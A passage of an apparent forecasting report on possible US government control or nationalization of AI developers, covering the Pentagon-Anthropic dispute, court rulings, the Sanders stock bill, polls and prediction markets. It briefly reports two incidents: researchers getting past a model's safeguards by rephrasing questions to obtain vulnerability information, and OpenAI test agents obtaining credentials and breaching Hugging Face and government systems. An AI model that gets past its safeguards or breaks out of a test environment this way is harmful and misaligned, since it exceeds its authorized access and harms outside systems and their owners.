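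That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth thought that a company should have no say over lawful military operations, and in January 2026 he ordered the new term into every AI contract. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) criticizes the government but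 agrees that a supplier that can restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

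### The ultimatum and the blacklist

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

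The following afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that the order could have cut Anthropic off from the computing power it gets from Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors.

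Endrias and Rozenshtein saw this as the start of a "partial nationalization" of the industry, in which the government tries to seize a technology and destroys the company if it can't. That stretches the term, since no official gained power to run Anthropic. But the ban involved some compulsion. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company failed to cooperate while agencies phased out Claude, and American forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of his announcement.

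Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. The usage limits had been in place for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from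 other suppliers.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability could justify treating Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao. That reasoning would apply to every leading developer. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion.

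| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defense procurement law dating from 2010 | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
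| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful, since Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Court set aside the designation and the wider bans | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The results are compatible, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion, not an open refusal to sell on the buyer's terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, raises a similar concern about ordinary licensing terms in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

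On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the judges ignored his own words about the company's "ideology". Anthropic also objects that it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

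If the ruling survives, it may make a seizure less likely while giving the government more control over developers. Officials have less need to take over a company if they can inflict heavy losses on it by barring the military's suppliers from using its product.

### Why the government chose exclusion

The government's two threats contradict each other as legal arguments, because one implies that Claude is essential to defense and the other that it is intolerable. Judge Lin counted this against the government. But the threats work well together as bargaining tactics, since either one would harm the company if it refused.

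The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from". OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work the day after the ban, and by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have kept limits much like Anthropic's, but Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may allow any lawful use, with limits tied to laws and policies that the government can change. If so, the Pentagon objected mainly to a company, rather than the government, setting the limits.

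Compelling Anthropic would also have gained the Pentagon little. An order could have cancelled the contract terms for the existing Claude, but Anthropic would still have trained the next version. The appeals court stressed this dependence, writing that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". An official who worries that a supplier will build its own values into future models should worry even more if the supplier is working against its will.

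The law also favoured exclusion. On Rozenshtein's reading of the Defense Production Act, Anthropic had grounds to contest an order to supply an unrestricted or retrained Claude, but a customer's decision to stop buying is much harder to challenge. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth wanted a "clean break" instead of a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Lin found that another motive was to make an example of Anthropic. A public ban served that purpose better than an order that would have kept the company as a supplier.

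None of this would hold if every acceptable supplier refused. In an invented example, the military has four possible suppliers, and each has a 20% chance of refusing a given demand. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose that one demand in twenty is so extreme that each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing it. The chance of a unanimous refusal becomes

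(0.95 × 0.2⁴) + (0.05 × 0.8⁴) ≈ 2.2%

which is about 14 times higher. There is some evidence that developers' refusals would be correlated. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, and OpenAI publicly claimed similar limits. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to how extreme the government's demands are than to how many companies sell AI.

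The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic but did not issue a compulsory order. The 1948 law that lets a president take over a plant applies only after a company refuses such an order, so a developer defying a signed order would be much stronger evidence of a coming seizure than another blacklisting.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second clash with Anthropic began with a safety finding. Roytburg describes media reports that Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found that rephrasing a question could get past its safeguards and produce information about software vulnerabilities. They reportedly took the finding to the White House and, according to some reports, told Anthropic first. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells competing models, so some analysts questioned its motives.

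On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement for foreign users, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. The company called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick.

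Dozens of security executives backed Anthropic in a letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They argued that any model built to write secure code will have this ability. One signatory, Chris Wysopal, added that defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so withdrawing them hurts defenders as well as attackers. He thought the government should have told Anthropic about the problem and let the company fix it. He also objected that nothing about the decision was "open and public".

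David Linthicum, a technology analyst, predicted that the two sides would settle their dispute within 48 hours. The dispute lasted nearly three weeks, until foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In June, the Commerce Department authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to a law firm's note cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

If the security executives were right that rival models had the same ability, seizing Anthropic would have achieved little. The case for seizure would be stronger if only one developer had a capability, or if the danger were inside the company, such as a foreign power stealing its weights, because limits on customers don't address such dangers.

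### AI agents that break into other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a failure of this internal kind. Several of its models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, Meta reported that its AI had also hacked another company. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that OpenAI's models went rogue, because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly.

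OpenAI's agents reportedly breached federal government websites, which would make the government itself a victim. When TIME asked Trump about the reports on 28 September, he replied that companies were not allowed to do that and could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). He added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

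A penalty would leave OpenAI's managers in charge, as would the Federal Trade Commission's demand for records about safety incidents. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the cause, mandatory rules for isolating tests would address the problem more directly than a change of owner, since government staff would have to contain the same models. Officials might still want control of a lab if it failed repeatedly after such rules took effect, or if a breach disrupted something like a power grid. An order to halt a training run would be an early sign that officials had stopped trusting the company to manage its own tests.

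### War and rivalry with China

War has the best historical record as a trigger, but the 2026 conflict with Iran did not lead to the seizure of any AI developer. This is only weak evidence about a larger war, because the military could get the AI it wanted from willing suppliers and the government did not have to ration computing power. The conflict was closer to Vietnam, when the government took over no companies, than to the world wars.

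The conflict did affect the courts. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases of AI during "an active military conflict". Judges might also be reluctant to halt a wartime seizure in its first weeks, which would give officials enough time to copy a model. But letting the military take over a supplier is a much bigger step than letting it choose one, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman during a war.

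A war over Taiwan would put much more pressure on AI companies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so losing access to them would make data center capacity scarce. That scarcity would make it easier for the president to make the findings that the Defense Production Act requires before he allocates computing power. The first orders would probably go to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, so OpenAI and Anthropic might lose much of their computing capacity without receiving an order themselves.

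Official proposals for competing with China have so far favoured funding AI companies over seizing them. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence. Despite the name, the commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies. Trump's public statements suggest that he sees little urgency. He said in an interview that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. He could become less confident if a Chinese model clearly overtook the American ones.

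One Senate bill mentions nationalization, though it mainly addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over code and model weights on request. The department would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not authorize a seizure, but its passage would still matter to a forecast because officials would already have a plan and staff who knew the models when an emergency came.

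### Reasons to expect less than a takeover

On 28 September, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalize the leading labs, and he said no. On taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." His refusal is some evidence against a seizure, which would probably need his order. But his attitude to Anthropic has changed quickly. In February, he said the government would never do business with the company again. By April, White House officials were discussing joint work on its Mythos model, and on 27 September he had dinner with Amodei. He could turn against the company again just as quickly. His answer also covers only his own presidency, which ends in January 2029, and he may not have been thinking of temporary control of a lab.

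Competition among suppliers is a more durable protection, though mainly against the consequences of a refusal. A wartime chip shortage would affect every developer at once, and having more developers increases the chance that one of them causes a serious accident. In June, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Roytburg reports, but competition protects developers only if their models are close substitutes. If one model became so much better than the others that the military depended on it anyway, its developer would take a much greater risk by refusing than Anthropic did.

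## Economic and political triggers: financial failure, large profits and public demands for ownership

Financial failure or large profits could bring a leading AI developer under government control, even without a war or a dangerous model. The developer might run out of money and accept federal control in return for a rescue, or it might grow so valuable that voters demand a share. A rescue is much easier legally, because the owners of a failing company will often agree to terms that the owners of a thriving one would fight in court.

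### When a developer runs out of money

The leading developers have committed to spending money they do not yet have. Anthropic had about $800 billion of computing commitments, roughly six times its cash, according to Mowshowitz's account of its October filing. In June, Munis (2026) pointed out in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was profitable. Both therefore depend on rapid growth, or on investors who continue to expect it.

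In August 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the companies' business is weak because training is expensive, models lose their value within months, and competitors a few months behind give similar ones away. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each into two parts. Congress would oversee the research and products, as it does the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Executives and investors would get no payout, and staff would move to civil service pay.

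Schneier and Sanders's explanation of why the labs might fail also gives officials a reason not to rescue them. If similar models are available cheaply, most of a failed lab's customers could switch to another model. Moving the lab's staff to civil service pay would also drive away many of the researchers who make it worth rescuing. Schneier and Sanders are content for those researchers to leave, which makes sense if the whole industry has collapsed and nobody else is paying more. If only OpenAI failed, Google could hire them within weeks.

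A single bankrupt lab would probably find private buyers first. Federal control is more likely if several developers fail at once, if the only serious bidder is foreign, or if a default threatens the cloud companies and lenders that paid for data centers. The last of these is a real danger because so much money is involved. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) cites an estimate that US spending on AI data centers will reach about $2 trillion by 2030. But the government could support the lenders and leave the lab to its creditors.

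Federal support could also arrive before a failure. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", then backed away from the idea when critics attacked it online. Brookings compares this with the land grants and cheap loans that railroads received from 1862. The railroads used their local monopolies to overcharge farmers, and in 1887, 25 years after the aid began, Congress created a commission to regulate them but let the owners keep their companies. A guarantee with conditions like Chrysler's in 1980 would give the government a say in a developer's decisions from the start.

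Schneier and Sanders gave no date or probability for a collapse. Two months after their essay, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so investors had not yet rejected the company.

### The Sanders bill

High valuations lead to demands for public ownership. On 18 June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half the stock of every large AI company without compensation. Sovereign wealth funds usually invest a government's surplus revenue (Schena, 2026), but this one would start with shares that companies hand over as a tax.

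Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50%. One with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. A founder who had owned 10% would then own 5%, and the company's cash would not change. The requirement would apply again whenever the company issued stock, although Bernie Sanders calls it a one-time tax. A developer that gave its staff a million shares would owe the Treasury another million.

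The bill covers many companies besides the leading developers, including Nvidia. It applies to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, the chips and computers in them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations.

The bill would give the Treasury half of every class of stock, so special voting shares would not protect founders. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's share classes, Mark Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes would fall to about 30%. At Anthropic, the government would presumably get a second Class F share and a second Class T share, giving it and the trust equal votes in choosing most directors. The bill has no rule for breaking a tie. For corporations, it counts only stock as equity, so the effect on OpenAI's board would depend on whether the nonprofit's power to appoint directors is attached to its stock.

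With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one alone. It would often win anyway, because some private shareholders don't vote. If a fifth of the private votes went uncast, the government would hold 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60% of its stock, which would give the government an outright majority.

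An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and place representatives on company boards. The president would choose its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue those goals even if doing so harmed the company, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

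In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes him as saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The commission could press each developer separately for caution, but a joint slowdown might be illegal.

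The bill would also break companies up by requiring every covered company to separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days of enactment. Read literally, the rule would bar companies such as Amazon from holding shares in Anthropic. The deadline looks unworkable, since the reorganization of the electricity holding companies after 1935 took about two decades. If the bill passed, it could settle forecasting questions about both breakup and government ownership.

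The bill's sponsor estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The payments assume that the fund distributes 5% of its value, or $350 billion, each year. The money would have to come from dividends or from selling shares, and unprofitable companies rarely pay dividends. When reporters asked about this, he said the public could not lose money on stock it got for free. The bill also bars the fund from bailing out a failing AI company, although Congress could still pay for a rescue another way.

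The bill has one sponsor and has not advanced since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced.

### OpenAI's offer and the administration's response

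OpenAI has proposed a much smaller transfer. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, relays reports that OpenAI executives were discussing a 5% government stake by July 2026, having first raised the idea of a stake with the White House more than a year earlier. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake was worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. The talks were at an early stage, other developers might be asked for the same share, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Sam Altman also told Bernie Sanders in a meeting that he supported public equity in AI companies but not a 50% stake.

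President Trump liked the general idea of a government stake. Axios' *Trump* (2026) quotes him saying in June that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". The White House did not say how large a share it wanted or what it would do with it. His officials reportedly disagreed about where to put the shares. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to use the equity for Trump Accounts, the new savings accounts for children. A fund could vote its shares as a block, while spreading them over millions of accounts might give officials no influence.

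It is unclear whether Anthropic took part in such talks. In early June, Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cited reports that officials had held preliminary discussions with both OpenAI and Anthropic about buying shares or sharing profits. A month later, an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were only about sharing profits.

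The proposals differ enormously in the control they would give.

| Proposal | Government's share of votes | Other powers | Could it run the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer | At most 5% | None reported | No |
| The same, with a golden share like U.S. Steel's | At most 5% | Vetoes over named decisions | No, but it could block some plans |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Seats on the board | Often, if some private holders did not vote |
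| Sanders bill, after an underpayment | 60% | Seats on the board | Yes |
| Schneier and Sanders's plan | 100% | Oversight by Congress | Yes |

Deutscher notes that nobody knows whether officials would ask AI companies for a golden share, which would matter more than the exact size of the stake.

### What voters support

The best-known poll on ownership, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), found majority support for a law that would make AI companies hand over half their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June, and named Senator Bernie Sanders in the question for some of them, chosen at random. Among respondents who were not given his name, 69% supported the law, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Among those who were, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. The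 overall gap could be chance, since splitting the sample makes each figure less precise.

Questions about *government* ownership get very different answers. Opinion Today (2026) reports a CNBC poll from July in which 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies, 49% said it was not, and 32% were undecided. In August 2025, the Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 voters about a "significant ownership stake in a private company", and 23% thought it appropriate. Yet 43% of the same voters favoured the Intel stake and 38% opposed it. They also preferred a quick sale of the shares by 43% to 32%.

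Support ranges from 19% to 69%, depending on whether the question mentions the government or the American public, and whether it mentions AI companies or companies in general. Opponents of the Sanders bill would campaign against government ownership, and the bill's 69% support would probably fall.

Government control of AI companies is more popular than government ownership. In Verasight's survey, 81% said the government should be able to block the release of an AI system that poses a risk, with almost no difference between the parties. Asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. These answers favour licensing and release orders, which do not change who owns the companies.

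Data centers provoke more practical opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, while 21% supported them. On 3 November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

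Those votes are good evidence that developers will find it harder and more expensive to build, but poor evidence about seizure. Someone who votes against a data center because of electricity bills or noise has expressed no view on who should own OpenAI. A publicly owned lab would need data centers too, and a government with half the stock would profit from them.

National polls are also a poor guide to what Congress will do. Verasight found 89% support for making companies submit their most powerful models to independent review, but in July even government review was still voluntary. If 89% support has not produced that rule, 69% support is unlikely to lead Congress to transfer $7 trillion of stock. The polls are a better guide to what candidates will promise. Bernie Sanders told the Associated Press that he would raise the issue on the campaign trail (Newsday, 2026). If a crisis came, Congress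 would already have a popular proposal drafted.

### The argument over public ownership

Companies trained their models on books, code, songs and conversations that millions of people produced, so the senator argues that the public should own part of the result and help direct it. His bill cites Alaska, which has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund for decades. Schneier and Sanders expect public labs to be more transparent and waste less on rival training runs.

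In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) treats ownership of AI as a question of sovereignty and thinks the present owners should receive no compensation. Many readers had taken his earlier call for nationalization as a plea for a bailout, which he rejects. He hopes the government can use the Defense Production Act, but the act does not authorize the transfer of a company's shares, and confiscation would face a Fifth Amendment challenge.

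In a piece for the R Street Institute, Thierer opposes any government ownership of AI companies, including small stakes. He argues that hard nationalization and soft "partnerships" both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Once the government is a co-owner, he argues, officials have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches go ahead. He expects innovation to slow because good ideas would no longer be sorted from bad ones through competition. The American Action Forum makes a similar prediction about putting the government in the boardroom.

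Slower innovation will not trouble people who, like the bill's sponsor, want AI to slow down. Thierer's better argument is for his alternative of broad taxes and general regulation. A tax on profits could pay for the same benefits without giving officials votes in AI companies, and regulators would have no financial interest in the companies they supervise. By contrast, a government with a $7 trillion fund would lose $350 billion if a safety rule cut share prices by 5%, as much as a year's payments to the public.

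One argument for public ownership over a profits tax is that the tax raises nothing from AI companies that make no profit, even though their shares are already worth trillions. Owning stock would let the public benefit from profits that investors expect but the companies have not yet earned. That is a serious advantage if the companies eventually become very profitable and find ways to avoid tax. But non-voting shares would provide the same benefit, so this is not an argument for government control.

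### Whether a small stake would protect a developer

OpenAI apparently hopes that offering a 5% stake in the company will reduce the pressure to give up more. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure over model risks and how profits are shared. Bernie Sanders sees the same motive and dislikes it. In his Associated Press interview, he imagined people like Altman and Trump deciding to "buy off the public".

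In the AI version of the earlier seizure model, the firm paid the state 20 a year and kept 80, and seizure became worthwhile once its security value in the first year passed 78. If the state also owned 5% of the firm and received its share of the 80, it would get 24 a year, and the threshold would rise to about 104. This assumes that the firm pays out its profits. A stake in a company that pays no dividend provides no current income, although it would still lose value if a seizure drove away staff and customers.

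However, a small stake could make a larger one easier to take. If the plan needs an act of Congress, that law would create a fund, a method of valuing the shares and an agency to hold them, and a later Congress would only have to change the percentage. Chile bought 51% of its largest copper mines before it took the rest. By contrast, the US government sold its shares in General Motors and AIG after the 2008 crisis, and its recent stake in Intel has not led to a takeover. But the General Motors and AIG rescues were designed to be temporary, and nobody has proposed a date for selling a stake in OpenAI.

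A passive stake probably makes a hostile seizure slightly less likely and a rescue more likely. A government that had promised every citizen a share of OpenAI would find it awkward to let the company go bankrupt, and could demand control in return for new money.

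## Published forecasts, and how to build an estimate from the evidence

The most careful published forecast of government control over advanced AI came from a three-hour online workshop in 2025. IAPS listed 82 candidates and invited 26. Eleven took part, of whom six were professional forecasters and five were experts on American AI policy. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and two large AI companies.

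On average, the group gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, if someone in the United States builds such a system by the end of 2035. This forecast uses IAPS's strict definition of "government-led", which requires government control of both the training and the finished model.

### How the workshop reached its numbers

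IAPS used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which resembles the older Delphi method but doesn't push a group toward consensus. After some training in how to express uncertainty, participants privately wrote their forecasts and reasons. They then read each other's pseudonymous answers, looked at IAPS's data on 35 past innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts.

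| Who builds the system | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs, led by the government | 14% |
| One private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| A private lab, nationalized partway through | 4% |
| A private lab under legal compulsion | 3% |
| **Any government-led project** | **34%** |

The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of a perfectly rational and informed forecaster. The average range ran from 11% to 61%. Participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if the government led the project.

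Discussion changed few minds. Participants' first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. That figure would be the same if everyone had moved up by ten points, but IAPS also found that the average change was small. The average interval was slightly wider at the end than at the start.

Eight of the eleven participants said the historical data had led them to raise their overall forecast. In that data, the government-led share ranged from 23% to 78% across IAPS's five classes of innovation. Their forecasts still ended far below the 59% that IAPS's statistical tool produced when it weighted the five classes equally. Four participants thought the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project.

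### Why the 4% is too narrow to use as a forecast of nationalization

None of the 35 innovations came from a nationalized project, but this is a weak reason for a low forecast, although one participant cited it. IAPS started from lists of technologies and asked who had developed them, while a study of nationalization would start from companies and ask which ones the government took. The US government has mostly taken over businesses that were already operating, such as railroads, telephone networks and steel mills. A project would appear in IAPS's data as a nationalization only if it began in a private lab and moved to a government lab before it was finished. Even the Navy's takeover of radio in 1917 came after companies had built the stations.

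The workshop's definition has the same effect on the forecast. If the government took over OpenAI a month before the decisive training run began, the project would count as a government lab, but if it did so a month after the run ended, the project would not count as government-led. Two participants thought the later takeover more likely, because officials may not recognize what a training run will produce until they see the results. A nationalized lab that joined a larger project would count as part of a consortium. The 4% is therefore a minimum for these participants' combined probability of a takeover by 2035, given that someone in the United States builds the system.

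The 34% is conditional on an American group building the system by 2035, so a forecaster who gives that an 80% chance should multiply the 34% by 0.8, which gives about 27%. The coercive routes, nationalization and compulsion, add up to 7%, or 5.6% after the same adjustment.

IAPS held the workshop before the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, the June 2026 order on its models and Bernie Sanders's introduction of his bill. Until the Pentagon dispute, according to The Cairo Review, nationalization had come up mostly among AI safety specialists, in classified discussions and in speculative scenarios. Three participants had argued that the political climate did not support nationalization, and three said the same of compulsion. That argument is weaker now that a cabinet secretary has threatened compulsion and polls show support for public ownership. But the government showed in 2026 that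 it could put heavy pressure on a developer without taking it over, which is a reason to leave the 4% roughly where it was.

There is little evidence that the method works over ten years. IAPS cites two studies in support of the Delphi method's long-range accuracy and one on experienced forecasters. The study of experienced forecasters dealt only with things that change slowly, whereas a government takeover can happen in an afternoon.

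### Prices on Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasting sites show much higher probabilities. Kalshi's question resolves yes if the US government has "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030. PredictMarketCap recorded a price of 37% for it on 18 March 2026, and Octagon AI, which analyzes prediction markets, recorded 40% in April. Octagon AI's own model also gave 40%, so it adds little information beyond the market price.

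In late 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus, where people forecast for points instead of money, gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. The prices on Manifold are also from 2025.

| Question | Site and date | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control of any private AI company or project | Kalshi, April 2026 | Before 2030 | 40% |
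| Control of any US AI company or project | Metaculus, late 2025 | Before 2029 | 20% |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier developer | Manifold, 2025 | By 1 January 2030 | 78% |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier developer | Manifold, 2025 | By 1 January 2030 | 47% |
| Soft nationalization of OpenAI | Manifold, 2025 | By 1 January 2030 | 49% |
| Hard nationalization of OpenAI | Manifold, 2025 | By 1 January 2030 | 21% |
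| Soft nationalization of Anthropic | Manifold, 2025 | By 1 January 2030 | 50% |
| Hard nationalization of Anthropic | Manifold, 2025 | By 1 January 2030 | 25% |
| OpenAI nationalized or subject to the Defense Production Act | Manifold, early 2025 | Mid-2030 | 31% |

### How much of the difference comes from definitions

Manifold's soft and hard questions have the same deadline and appear on the same page, so the 31-point gap between them for any developer should come almost entirely from their different definitions. The soft version requires government control over only two of three areas: management, operations and finances.

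Some of the measures that qualify are mild. Mandatory security clearances for certain researchers would count as control over operations, as would federal approval of every foreign customer. The June 2026 order on foreign use of Anthropic's two best models arguably counted too while it lasted. If the government had also taken a golden share in Anthropic with vetoes over major decisions, as it did at U.S. Steel, the soft question could have resolved yes even with the founders still running the company.

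The number of eligible companies matters almost as much. Traders gave OpenAI a 21% chance of hard nationalization, compared with 47% for at least one developer. If the five risks listed on Manifold (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and all other frontier developers) were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80%. If traders checked these estimates against each other, the lower figure of 47% implies that they expected the government to take several developers together or none.

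Kalshi's price was double the Metaculus forecast, but definitions explain much less of this gap because the two questions are worded so similarly. Kalshi's deadline is a year later, and its price is several months more recent. Extending the annual risk implied by the Metaculus forecast to Kalshi's deadline gives about 24%. The remaining 16 points could reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began after the Metaculus forecast but before the Kalshi price, or differences between the people taking part.

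Kalshi's wording also covers "any" private AI company, which includes thousands of firms that are not leading developers. Octagon AI points out that the government's foreign-investment committee can impose an approved trustee on a company. The market might resolve to yes if a trustee took over a small Chinese-owned AI firm.

Another Manifold question, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, resolves yes if the government or leading news networks use the word "nationalization", or if a new government project becomes the country's leading lab, even if no private company loses anything. Traders put the probability of a yes by 2030 at 31%. Manifold's question on nationalization before 2029 lists the 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as an example, which suggests that control without majority ownership would count.

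### Thin markets and distant deadlines

Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts on Kalshi's control question when Octagon AI examined it in April 2026. The buyer and seller of a contract together put up about a dollar, so the 40% price was based on roughly $419 of trading. The price fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April and returned to 43% two days later, with no obvious news to explain either move. Manifold's question about the first nationalized lab had attracted 73 units of play money.

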